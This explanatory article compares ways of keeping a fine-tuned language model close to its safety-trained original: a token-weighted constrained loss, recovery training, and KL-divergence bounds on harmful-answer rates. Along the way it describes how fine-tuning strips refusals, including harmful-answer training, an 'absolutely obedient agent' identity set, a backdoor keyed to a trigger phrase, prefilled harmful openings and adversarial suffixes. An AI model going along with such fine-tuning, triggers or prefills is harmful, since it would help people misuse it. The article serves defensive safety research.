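# Keeping a fine-tuned language model close to its safe original: token-level matching and preference objectives compared

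## What fine-tuning does to a safe model, and what it means to stay close

A large language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to produce a base model, which continues any passage in a likely way. Further training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Many companies and researchers then train the assistant again on a few hundred or a few thousand of their own examples to make it better at their particular task. This last step, called fine-tuning, can make the assistant less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful.

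Keeping a model close to its safe original requires a fixed model to compare it with. That model, the aligned reference, is the safety-trained assistant from before the new fine-tuning, with its weights frozen. The copy that continues training is the fine-tuned model. The base model would be a poor reference because it has had no safety training and has no refusals to preserve.

### From next tokens to refusals

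Write $x$ for a prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, the last of which marks the end. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Supervised fine-tuning takes prompts paired with target answers and adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the targets become more probable. The loss for one pair is the cross-entropy

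$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A target token to which the model gave 50% probability adds 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the loss, and one to which it gave 1% adds 4.61. Harmful prompts affect the loss only if the training data includes them, so a model can lower its loss on school mathematics while its behaviour on questions about weapons drifts.

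Developers can use the same loss to teach refusals by pairing harmful prompts with answers that decline. They can also train on pairs of better and worse answers, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does. With either method, the aligned model learns to put most of its probability after a harmful prompt on openings such as "I'm sorry", and the rest of the answer follows from the opening. Researchers call alignment shallow when safety training changes little beyond those first few tokens.

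### A hundred harmless examples

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat is an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The share of harmful answers to their harmful test prompts rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on the same data, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

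In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses from far less data. They prepared three aligned references each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the released model, a version trained on 256 additional safety examples (Align-256), and a version trained on about 10,000 (Align-10k), for which GPT-4o wrote refusals to harmful requests. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, either updating all the weights or using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The table gives the percentage of harmful test prompts that each model answered harmfully, averaged over two random seeds.

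| Aligned reference | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, Align-256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, Align-10k | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, Align-256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
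| Qwen, Align-10k | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Training on 100 examples, seen five times in batches of 20, updates the weights 25 times. The source of the examples made little difference. With Dolly, another public instruction set, the rates of harmful answers after 100 examples were between 64.5% and 79.6%. The rate for a Llama model that the team had aligned with DPO rose from 0% to 67%. Even when the team picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, more than 52% of the answers were harmful.

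The recipe was harsh, though. With LoRA, 100 examples left the released Llama model's rate of harmful answers at 2.4%, lower than before fine-tuning. Updating all the weights also damaged that model's general ability. Its score on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen is better evidence that refusals are more fragile than knowledge, because after 100 examples the released Qwen model had lost under five points on MMLU while its rate of harmful answers had risen from 7.3% to 63.6%.

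The damage was easy to reverse. Ten safety examples brought the harmful response rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase, with no further training, cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Align-256 Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Align-10k version. Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning disrupts the last steps of computation, which turn the model's knowledge of harm into a refusal, without erasing that knowledge. They support this by reading each intermediate layer as if it were the last. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the network, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and higher.

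They also copied the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model and recovered 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal words. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost nothing but the output matrix comes after the final layer, so a nearly full transfer is close to guaranteed. For the recovery with ten examples, Guo and colleagues don't report how often the model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal), and a model that refused everything would also score 0%. Both Align-10k models lost more than ten points on BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, in the recovery that followed full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples.

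It is less clear than the table suggests how often ordinary fine-tuning does this kind of harm. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, and kept the version with the best task accuracy, as a practitioner would. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 5.1% of the time before fine-tuning and between 3.6% and 7.8% of the time afterwards, depending on the task. Harm generally rose in the first one or two passes over the data and then fell. Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers more often after fine-tuning than before on all four tasks.

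Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had earlier found that fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly substantially increased compliance with unsafe requests in both of their models, which had 1 and 7 billion parameters. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, training runs of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in their seed produced compliance rates from 73% to 82%. Most of the increase disappeared when they replaced the human-written target answers with answers generated by the same Llama model. This suggests that much of the increase came from the difference between the new text and the model's own.

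### Who decides that an answer is harmful

All these figures are harmful response rates, meaning the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when no attack is involved. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 test prompts, later named HEx-PHI, with 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 judged each answer, using the policy, the prompt and a rubric, and gave it a score from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as harmful. Guo and colleagues used the same prompts with GPT-4o mini as judge. Other teams use a classifier trained to flag unsafe text, such as Meta's Llama Guard, or search the answer for refusal phrases.

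The measured rate of harmful answers can depend on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on the same answers from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of the 520 Llama-3 answers to one kind of adversarial prompt, the HarmBench classifier marked 1.9% as harmful, OpenAI's moderation tool 7.7% and a human annotator 5.0%. For one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when only a 5 counted as harmful, rather than anything from 3 up. The judges disagree partly because they define a successful attack differently. A search for refusal phrases counts every answer that does not refuse, including an obviously absurd fake news story, while a judge based on consequences does not count that story. Some of the disagreement also comes from errors, such as the moderation tool flagging refusals because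 they mentioned bombs.

Fine-tuning can also introduce error into safety measurements. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B tended to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recorded a rise in unsafe ratings from 27.0% to 48.7%, which reflects lost coherence more than lost safety. Differences of a few points between two training methods are therefore weak evidence, especially when they come from one judge on one benchmark. Rises of sixty points are stronger evidence. When Wan and colleagues compared a weak attack with a very strong one, the gap appeared in every judge's scores, though its size ranged from 58 to 91 points.

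### Measuring the distance between two models

Closeness could mean closeness of weights, but a small change in weights can have a large effect on what a model writes. The usual measure compares output probabilities. For two models $P$ and $Q$ and one prompt, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y \mid x) \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models agree on every answer and positive otherwise. The model written first supplies the weights of the average, so the order matters. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averages over the answers of the aligned reference and grows large when the fine-tuned model has stopped giving answers that the reference gives often. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, averages over the answers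 of the fine-tuned model and grows large when it often gives answers that the reference would almost never give.

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, but the KL of whole answers splits into parts that a computer can handle. The probability of an answer is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Fix the first $t-1$ tokens and average the $t$-th term over the next token: the result is exactly the KL between the two next-token distributions at that position. Hence

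$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

This is the chain rule for KL, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) lists as a standard fact of information theory. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use it to estimate KL. They sample answers from $P$, compute the exact KL over the vocabulary at each position, and add up the results. The answers must come from $P$, because the same sum over text from another source is a different quantity.

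Guo and colleagues define drift away from aligned behaviour as the forward KL on harmful prompts. For a small change of weights $\Delta\theta$, this is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, where the Fisher matrix $F$ measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to weight changes in each direction. They estimate that a few directions dominate this response for refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the strongest response in one module of the last layer had grown 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with about 1.2-fold for science questions.

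### How closeness limits harm

Suppose that, for one prompt, the aligned reference answers harmfully with probability $b$ and the fine-tuned model with probability $a$. Sort all possible answers into two bins, harmful and harmless. The KL between the full distributions equals the KL between the two bins plus the average KL within them, and since the second part cannot be negative,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\ge\; a \log \frac{a}{b} + (1-a) \log \frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

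*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same inequality to correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prove a formula for the extreme case. If all of a model's answers fall in a set that the reference reaches with probability $b$, the model must lie at least $-\log b$ from the reference. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) gives a simpler but looser bound, under which the harmful rate changes by at most the square root of half the KL.

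The table assumes an aligned reference model that answers harmfully 1% of the time. For each harmful-answer rate, it shows the minimum KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the reference needed to reach that rate. A model at a listed reverse KL can therefore answer harmfully no more often than the rate beside it.

| Harmful answers from the fine-tuned model | Reverse KL, whole answer | Reverse KL per token, 200 tokens | Forward KL, whole answer |
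|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 nats | 0.0007 | 0.07 nats |
| 50% | 1.61 nats | 0.008 | 0.64 nats |
| 100% | 4.61 nats | 0.023 | infinite |

Exchanging the two models in the same argument gives the forward column. Because KL is convex, the inequality also holds for averages over a set of prompts, provided that the KL and the harmful rates are averaged over the same set.

These figures are upper bounds. A model can diverge from the original by 1.61 nats through changes in tone or layout alone, without becoming more harmful. The figures also apply to answers sampled from the model's probabilities, whereas many tests, including those of Qi and colleagues, always take the most probable next token. If a refusal and a compliant opening are nearly tied, a change with a tiny KL is enough to reverse their order and change the recorded answer.

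An average like those in the per-token column can hide a large change in behavior. Suppose that, given a harmful request, the reference begins with a compliant word 1% of the time and always completes such an answer harmfully. The fine-tuned model begins that way 50% of the time, and given the same beginning the two models agree on every later token. All 1.61 nats of divergence then come from the first token. The average over 200 tokens is only about 0.008 nats, even though the fine-tuned model now answers half of harmful requests.

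Two kinds of training are meant to prevent such a change. Token-level matching adds a term to the fine-tuning loss to keep the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities close to those of the aligned reference. This term often weights each token separately. A preference objective uses pairs of whole answers and rewards the model for favouring the aligned reference's answer over an unsafe one.

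## The case for matching the aligned model token by token

Matching the aligned model at every token of every answer would protect the fine-tuned model's refusals, but the model would then learn nothing from the new data. The argument for token-level matching is that a developer can constrain the model far less than that. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and that fine-tuning undoes the change at those same tokens. A loss that protects the opening of each answer should then keep the model safe while it learns a new task. The paper's experiments use Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, an open-weight model from Google.

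### Safety in the first few tokens

Both models nearly always refuse with the same few phrases. On the HEx-PHI prompts, Llama began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test how much these openings matter, Qi and colleagues began the base models' answers with them and let the models write the rest. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

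| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In ordinary text, refusals rarely turn into compliance halfway through, and base models have learned that pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its responses.

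To check whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the 330 prompts from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then computed the KL divergence between the aligned model and its base model at each token of those answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The low later values mean that once part of a harmful answer is written, the aligned model would continue it much as the base model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40.

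Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and suggest that it arises because models get few training examples of recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

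Two later papers explain shallow alignment in terms of gradients. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to strong gradients at early positions and a training signal that weakens later in the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives small gradients at late positions from autoregressive consistency, roughly a language model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. This result does not depend on the training objective, and the paper applies it to both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. If the result is right, switching between the two would not by itself deepen alignment.

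Other kinds of safety training can spread the change over more of the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment before it states a decision. The model's divergence from an unaligned counterpart extends across the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades.

### How fine-tuning removes the refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of 64. The model's harmful response rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

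The aligned model gives very little probability to a compliant opening after a harmful request, so the training loss and gradients were much larger on the first few tokens than on later ones. The team also sampled answers from the fine-tuned model and computed its KL divergence from the aligned model at each position, which was also largest at the first tokens.

Harmless data produced a similar pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat often opens with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the target answers in task datasets usually start with the answer itself. Fine-tuning has to lower the high probability the model assigns to its usual openings, so the gradients there are again large. Ten gradient steps on SQL Create Context, a set of questions to translate into database queries, raised the harmful response rate to 13.6%, and ten on Samsum, a summarization dataset, raised it to 22.1%. More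 than 600 steps brought the rates only a little higher, to 14.9% and 25.5%.

Qi and colleagues hypothesize that these large early updates also disturb the refusal openings at the same positions. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that much less safety was lost when the target answers came from the model itself, since those answers would open in the model's usual way.

Keeping the weights near their starting values can fail to prevent such shifts. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, trained a model on harmful examples under a tight limit on weight distance. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance from the aligned model went from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. The optimizer had found harmful weights without moving farther from the aligned model. This result favours constraining the model's outputs instead.

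### A loss that slows each token

Qi and colleagues replace the cross-entropy loss with a constrained loss, which for one prompt and target answer is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The developer chooses a positive number $\beta_t$ for each position, and a larger $\beta_t$ means a tighter constraint. To see what the loss does, write

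$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the aligned reference's log probability of the training token minus the fine-tuned model's. Each term of the loss then equals $\tfrac{2}{\beta_t}\log(1 + e^{\beta_t \Delta_t})$. The derivative of $\log(1+e^z)$ is $\sigma(z)$, and the reference is frozen, so the gradient of the term is

$$-\,w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t).$$

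Cross-entropy has the same gradient, but with $w_t = 1$. Training with the constrained loss is therefore ordinary fine-tuning with a weight on each token that changes during training. If $r$ is the fine-tuned model's probability of the token divided by the reference's, the weight is $2/(1+r^{\beta_t})$. The table shows the weight for a token with a reference probability of 0.001.

| Probability in the fine-tuned model | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 2 |
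|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.11 | 1.52 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 (start of training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

Once a token's probability has risen tenfold, it contributes almost nothing more to training at β = 2, whereas at β = 0.1 it still contributes nearly as much as in ordinary fine-tuning.

Because the weight depends on a ratio, the loss mainly restrains tokens to which the reference gave a low probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 in the reference can at most double, and at β = 2 its weight never falls below 0.4. The first word of a compliant answer to a harmful request starts from a very low probability, so its weight falls early. The same happens to the first word of a harmless task answer if the reference was likely to start differently. This is one reason the loss can reduce performance on the new task.

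As $\beta_t$ approaches zero, each term of the loss approaches cross-entropy plus a constant, and the constraint disappears. As $\beta_t$ grows, each term approaches $2\max(\Delta_t, 0)$, so training raises a token's probability only while it is below the reference model's.

Qi and colleagues describe a large $\beta_t$ as matching the aligned model's distribution. They prove that the limiting loss is zero only when the two next-token distributions are identical, but the proof assumes that every token in the vocabulary sometimes appears as the next token in the training data. An ordinary dataset doesn't meet this assumption because it has one target answer for each prompt, and so only one token at each position. For example, if the training answer opens with "Sure", the aligned model might open with "Sure" with probability 0.001 and with a refusal otherwise. A fine-tuned model that opens with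 "Sure" half the time then has a limiting loss of zero at that position, although its reverse KL from the aligned model there is 2.76 nats.

The loss also has a weight that is always positive, so every update pushes the training token's probability up. The loss can slow this rise but never reverse it. A KL penalty over the whole vocabulary would pull the probability back down. It would also register changes in all the other possible next tokens, which the constrained loss leaves out. The constrained loss is therefore a weaker form of matching, but it adds little computation, since the developer can compute the reference's probability of each training token once, before training, and store a single number per token. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, training took 5% to 7% longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

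### The derivation from reinforcement learning

The form of the loss comes from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, by nearly the same route that leads to DPO. Treat the text so far, $s = (x, y_{<t})$, as a state and the next token $z$ as an action. A reward arrives when the answer is complete, and $V(s,z)$ is the reward that the best policy can expect after adding $z$. At each position, the model should choose tokens that improve the expected reward, minus a penalty of $\beta_t$ times its reverse KL from the reference. The policy that solves this problem is

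$$\pi^*(z \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)\, e^{V(s,z)/\beta_t},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the value gives

$$V(s,z) = \beta_t \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta_t \log Z(s).$$

Fine-tuning data contains no rewards. Qi and colleagues assume instead that the person who supplied the data considers its answers at least as good as the reference's own. They set the probability that the training token is the better choice to $\sigma$ of its value minus the average value of a token drawn from the reference. When they insert the expression for $V$, the $Z(s)$ terms cancel and the probability becomes

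$$\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s)} + \beta_t\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right).$$

(In the paper, the two models appear inside the KL in the opposite order, which doesn't affect the next step.) A KL is never negative, so dropping it gives a lower bound. Replacing $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$ and maximizing the logarithm of that bound gives the constrained loss.

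This derivation replaces DPO's rejected answer with an average token from the aligned reference, represented by a KL term that drops out at the end. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the gradient of the constrained loss keeps DPO's adaptive weight but has nothing that lowers the probability of an unsafe alternative. They conclude that the remaining signal is too weak on its own and needs hand-tuned values of $\beta_t$.

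The derivation also assumes that the answers in the new data are better than the reference model's. This is false when the new data is harmful, which is the case that matters most, and the model then learns to treat worse answers as better. Any protection in that case comes only from the size of $\beta_t$.

### Results on Llama-2 and Gemma

In the experiments, $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for every later token. The developer needs no safety examples or pairs of answers, and does not have to know whether the new data is harmful. Qi and colleagues recommend that companies selling fine-tuning as a service consider applying the loss to whatever their customers upload.

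The fine-tuned model begins as a copy of the reference, so every token's weight is 1 and the first step is identical to ordinary fine-tuning. This is a problem because ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data raised the harmful response rate to 76.4% in four steps. Qi and colleagues therefore increase the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, so that the weights have time to adjust.

They trained on three kinds of harmful data. The first was the set of 100 harmful answers. The second was 100 examples that taught the model to describe itself as an absolutely obedient agent and to open every answer by agreeing. The third planted a backdoor by combining refusals to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers to 100 requests that ended in a trigger of three nonsense words. They also trained on Samsum, SQL Create Context and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives harmful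 response rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Llama before | Llama, ordinary | Llama, constrained | Gemma before | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Obedient identity | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 | 0 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
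| Backdoor, no trigger | 1.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Samsum | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The effect on harmful data is far larger than any disagreement between judges could explain. Performance on the new tasks mostly fell only slightly. Llama's score for word overlap with the reference summaries in Samsum fell from 51.7 with ordinary fine-tuning to 50.1 with the constrained loss, and its score on database queries fell from 99.1 to 98.5. The difference was larger in mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 25.5% to 41.7%, while the constrained loss raised it to only 37.4%, about a quarter less improvement. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K was no lower with the constrained loss (63.6%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (63.3%).

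To test whether the emphasis on early tokens matters, Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with one value of β at every position.

| β | Harmful rate after 100 harmful answers | Harmful rate after obedient identity | Samsum score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 2, then 0.1 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 50.1 | 37.4 |
| 0.1 throughout | 86.2 | 41.6 | 51.7 | 39.4 |
| 0.5 throughout | 7.2 | 17.1 | 49.8 | 34.8 |
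| 2 throughout | 0.5 | 3.4 | 42.5 | 2.1 |

A weak constraint on every token gave almost no protection from the harmful answers, while a strong one severely reduced accuracy in mathematics. The mixed setting was both safer and more accurate than a uniform setting of 0.5, which is good evidence for the claim about early tokens.

With β = 2 throughout (bottom row), the model scored 2.1% on GSM8K, down from the aligned reference's 25.5%. A tight constraint of this form therefore does not keep the model where it started. One would expect this of a loss that does not match the full distribution.

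Another set of runs tested the constrained loss and the gradual start separately. On the 100 harmful answers, a gradual start with ordinary cross-entropy did not help (89.4%), the constrained loss without a gradual start gave 29.1%, and the two together gave 4.6%. On the obedient-identity data, the constrained loss alone left the rate at 69.6%. The loss therefore works against harmful data, but it depends on a gradual start.

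On harmless data, most of the safety benefit came from raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. With this warmup and ordinary cross-entropy, Llama's harmful response rate was 3.8% after fine-tuning on Samsum, 3.3% after SQL Create Context and 2.9% after GSM8K. Adding the constrained loss changed these rates to 3.2%, 3.2% and 2.0%, differences too small to mean much, and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 41.6% to 37.4%. Without warmup, the constrained loss left the rate after Samsum at 23.1%, practically the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues' conclusion that the improvement comes mostly from the loss therefore holds for the harmful data, but a developer with harmless data could have had nearly all of the benefit from warmup alone. The results also support their explanation that harmless fine-tuning weakens safety through large early updates.

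### Teaching a model to return to refusal

If alignment is shallow, another remedy is to deepen it before anyone fine-tunes the model. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training draws, the model learned to refuse straight after the request. In the other half, it learned to refuse after the request and the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The resulting text is incoherent. In one case, the first instruction for making a bomb is followed directly by "I cannot fulfill your request". Neither human writers nor the model would produce such incoherent text unprompted.

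These examples received a fifth of the weight in the loss. The rest went to harmless Alpaca instructions with answers that the original Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote, to preserve its ordinary behaviour. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers when the team supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, for different maximum lengths of the harmful start used in training.

| Longest harmful start in training | 5 tokens supplied | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
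|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

The protection works against harmful answer openings roughly as long as those used in training, and against somewhat longer ones when the training openings are long. It also reduced the success of other attacks. Adversarial suffixes are strings of characters that an optimizer searches for to make a model comply. Their success rate on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. About 70% of that improvement came from answers that began to comply and then turned into refusals. Requests disguised as programming tasks still succeeded 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%.

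The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming barely changed. None of these tests was designed to measure over-refusal.

The recovery training also helped the model stay safe during later fine-tuning on harmless data. After ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum, its harmful response rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model, and after SQL Create Context it was 3.8%, compared with 15.4%. The model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. Its harmful response rate was 55.2% after the 100 harmful answers, 53.9% after the obedient-identity data, and 80.0% after the backdoor data when the trigger was present. These rates are lower than the original model's but still far from safe. Recovery examples teach the model what to do after a bad start to an answer,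 and harmful fine-tuning can teach it to do the opposite. Adding the constrained loss to recovery training reduced the three rates to 5.2%, 3.0% and 12.7%, but the combination was not consistently better than the constrained loss alone.

Later work suggests that part of this ability exists without such training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply are inserted into the middle of a harmful answer, the model's internal activations at those tokens separate harmful from harmless text. The separation grows as the answer gets longer. A serving system can use this separation to stop a harmful answer at any depth.

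### The constrained loss on newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023 and the first Gemma models from early 2024. Two groups have since tested the constrained loss on newer models while proposing their own methods, and both found that it helps less than in the original experiments.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The tasks were GSM8K, SST-2 (judging whether a sentence is positive or negative) and AG News (sorting news items by topic). The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to requests from the StrongREJECT and HarmBench test sets, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Each cell gives the result for ordinary fine-tuning first, then for the constrained loss. The last column also gives the accuracy before fine-tuning.

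| Model and task | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | Task accuracy (before; ordinary; constrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 71.3; 10.9 | 94.5; 80.0 | 56.6; 81.7; 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 92.7; 15.9 | 95.0; 45.5 | 87.2; 95.9; 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 83.7; 16.9 | 95.0; 45.5 | 83.2; 89.9; 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 81.5; 61.3 | 87.0; 78.5 | 73.4; 75.6; 77.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 63.3; 13.1 | 77.0; 34.5 | 42.8; 46.4; 43.7 |
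| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 89.5; 26.5 | 86.0; 42.5 | 73.5; 75.7; 78.6 |

The constrained loss lowered every rate of harmful answers, often by a great deal, but none of these models ended up near its original level of safety. On Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning raised the GSM8K score by 25 points, while the constrained loss did not raise it at all. When the AG News data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed Qwen's safety, so there was little damage for the constrained loss to prevent.

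Lu and colleagues obtained better protection on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained on four tasks for 20 passes over at most 1,000 examples, a tenth of them again harmful. The average harmful response rate was 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 25.1% with the constrained loss, which they call DeepAlign. Three other published defences left the rate between 52% and 63%, and Lu and colleagues' own method reduced it to 5.7%. When they raised the harmful share of the SST-2 data from 5% to 30%, the rate under the constrained loss rose from 21.5% to 33.3%.

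Lu and colleagues note that the constraint lowers accuracy on classification tasks, because the answer is a single token and falls entirely within the tightly constrained opening. Accuracy dropped by about 1.5 points on both SST-2 and AG News. The constrained model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell much further, from 43.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 33.6%, though on only 105 test prompts.

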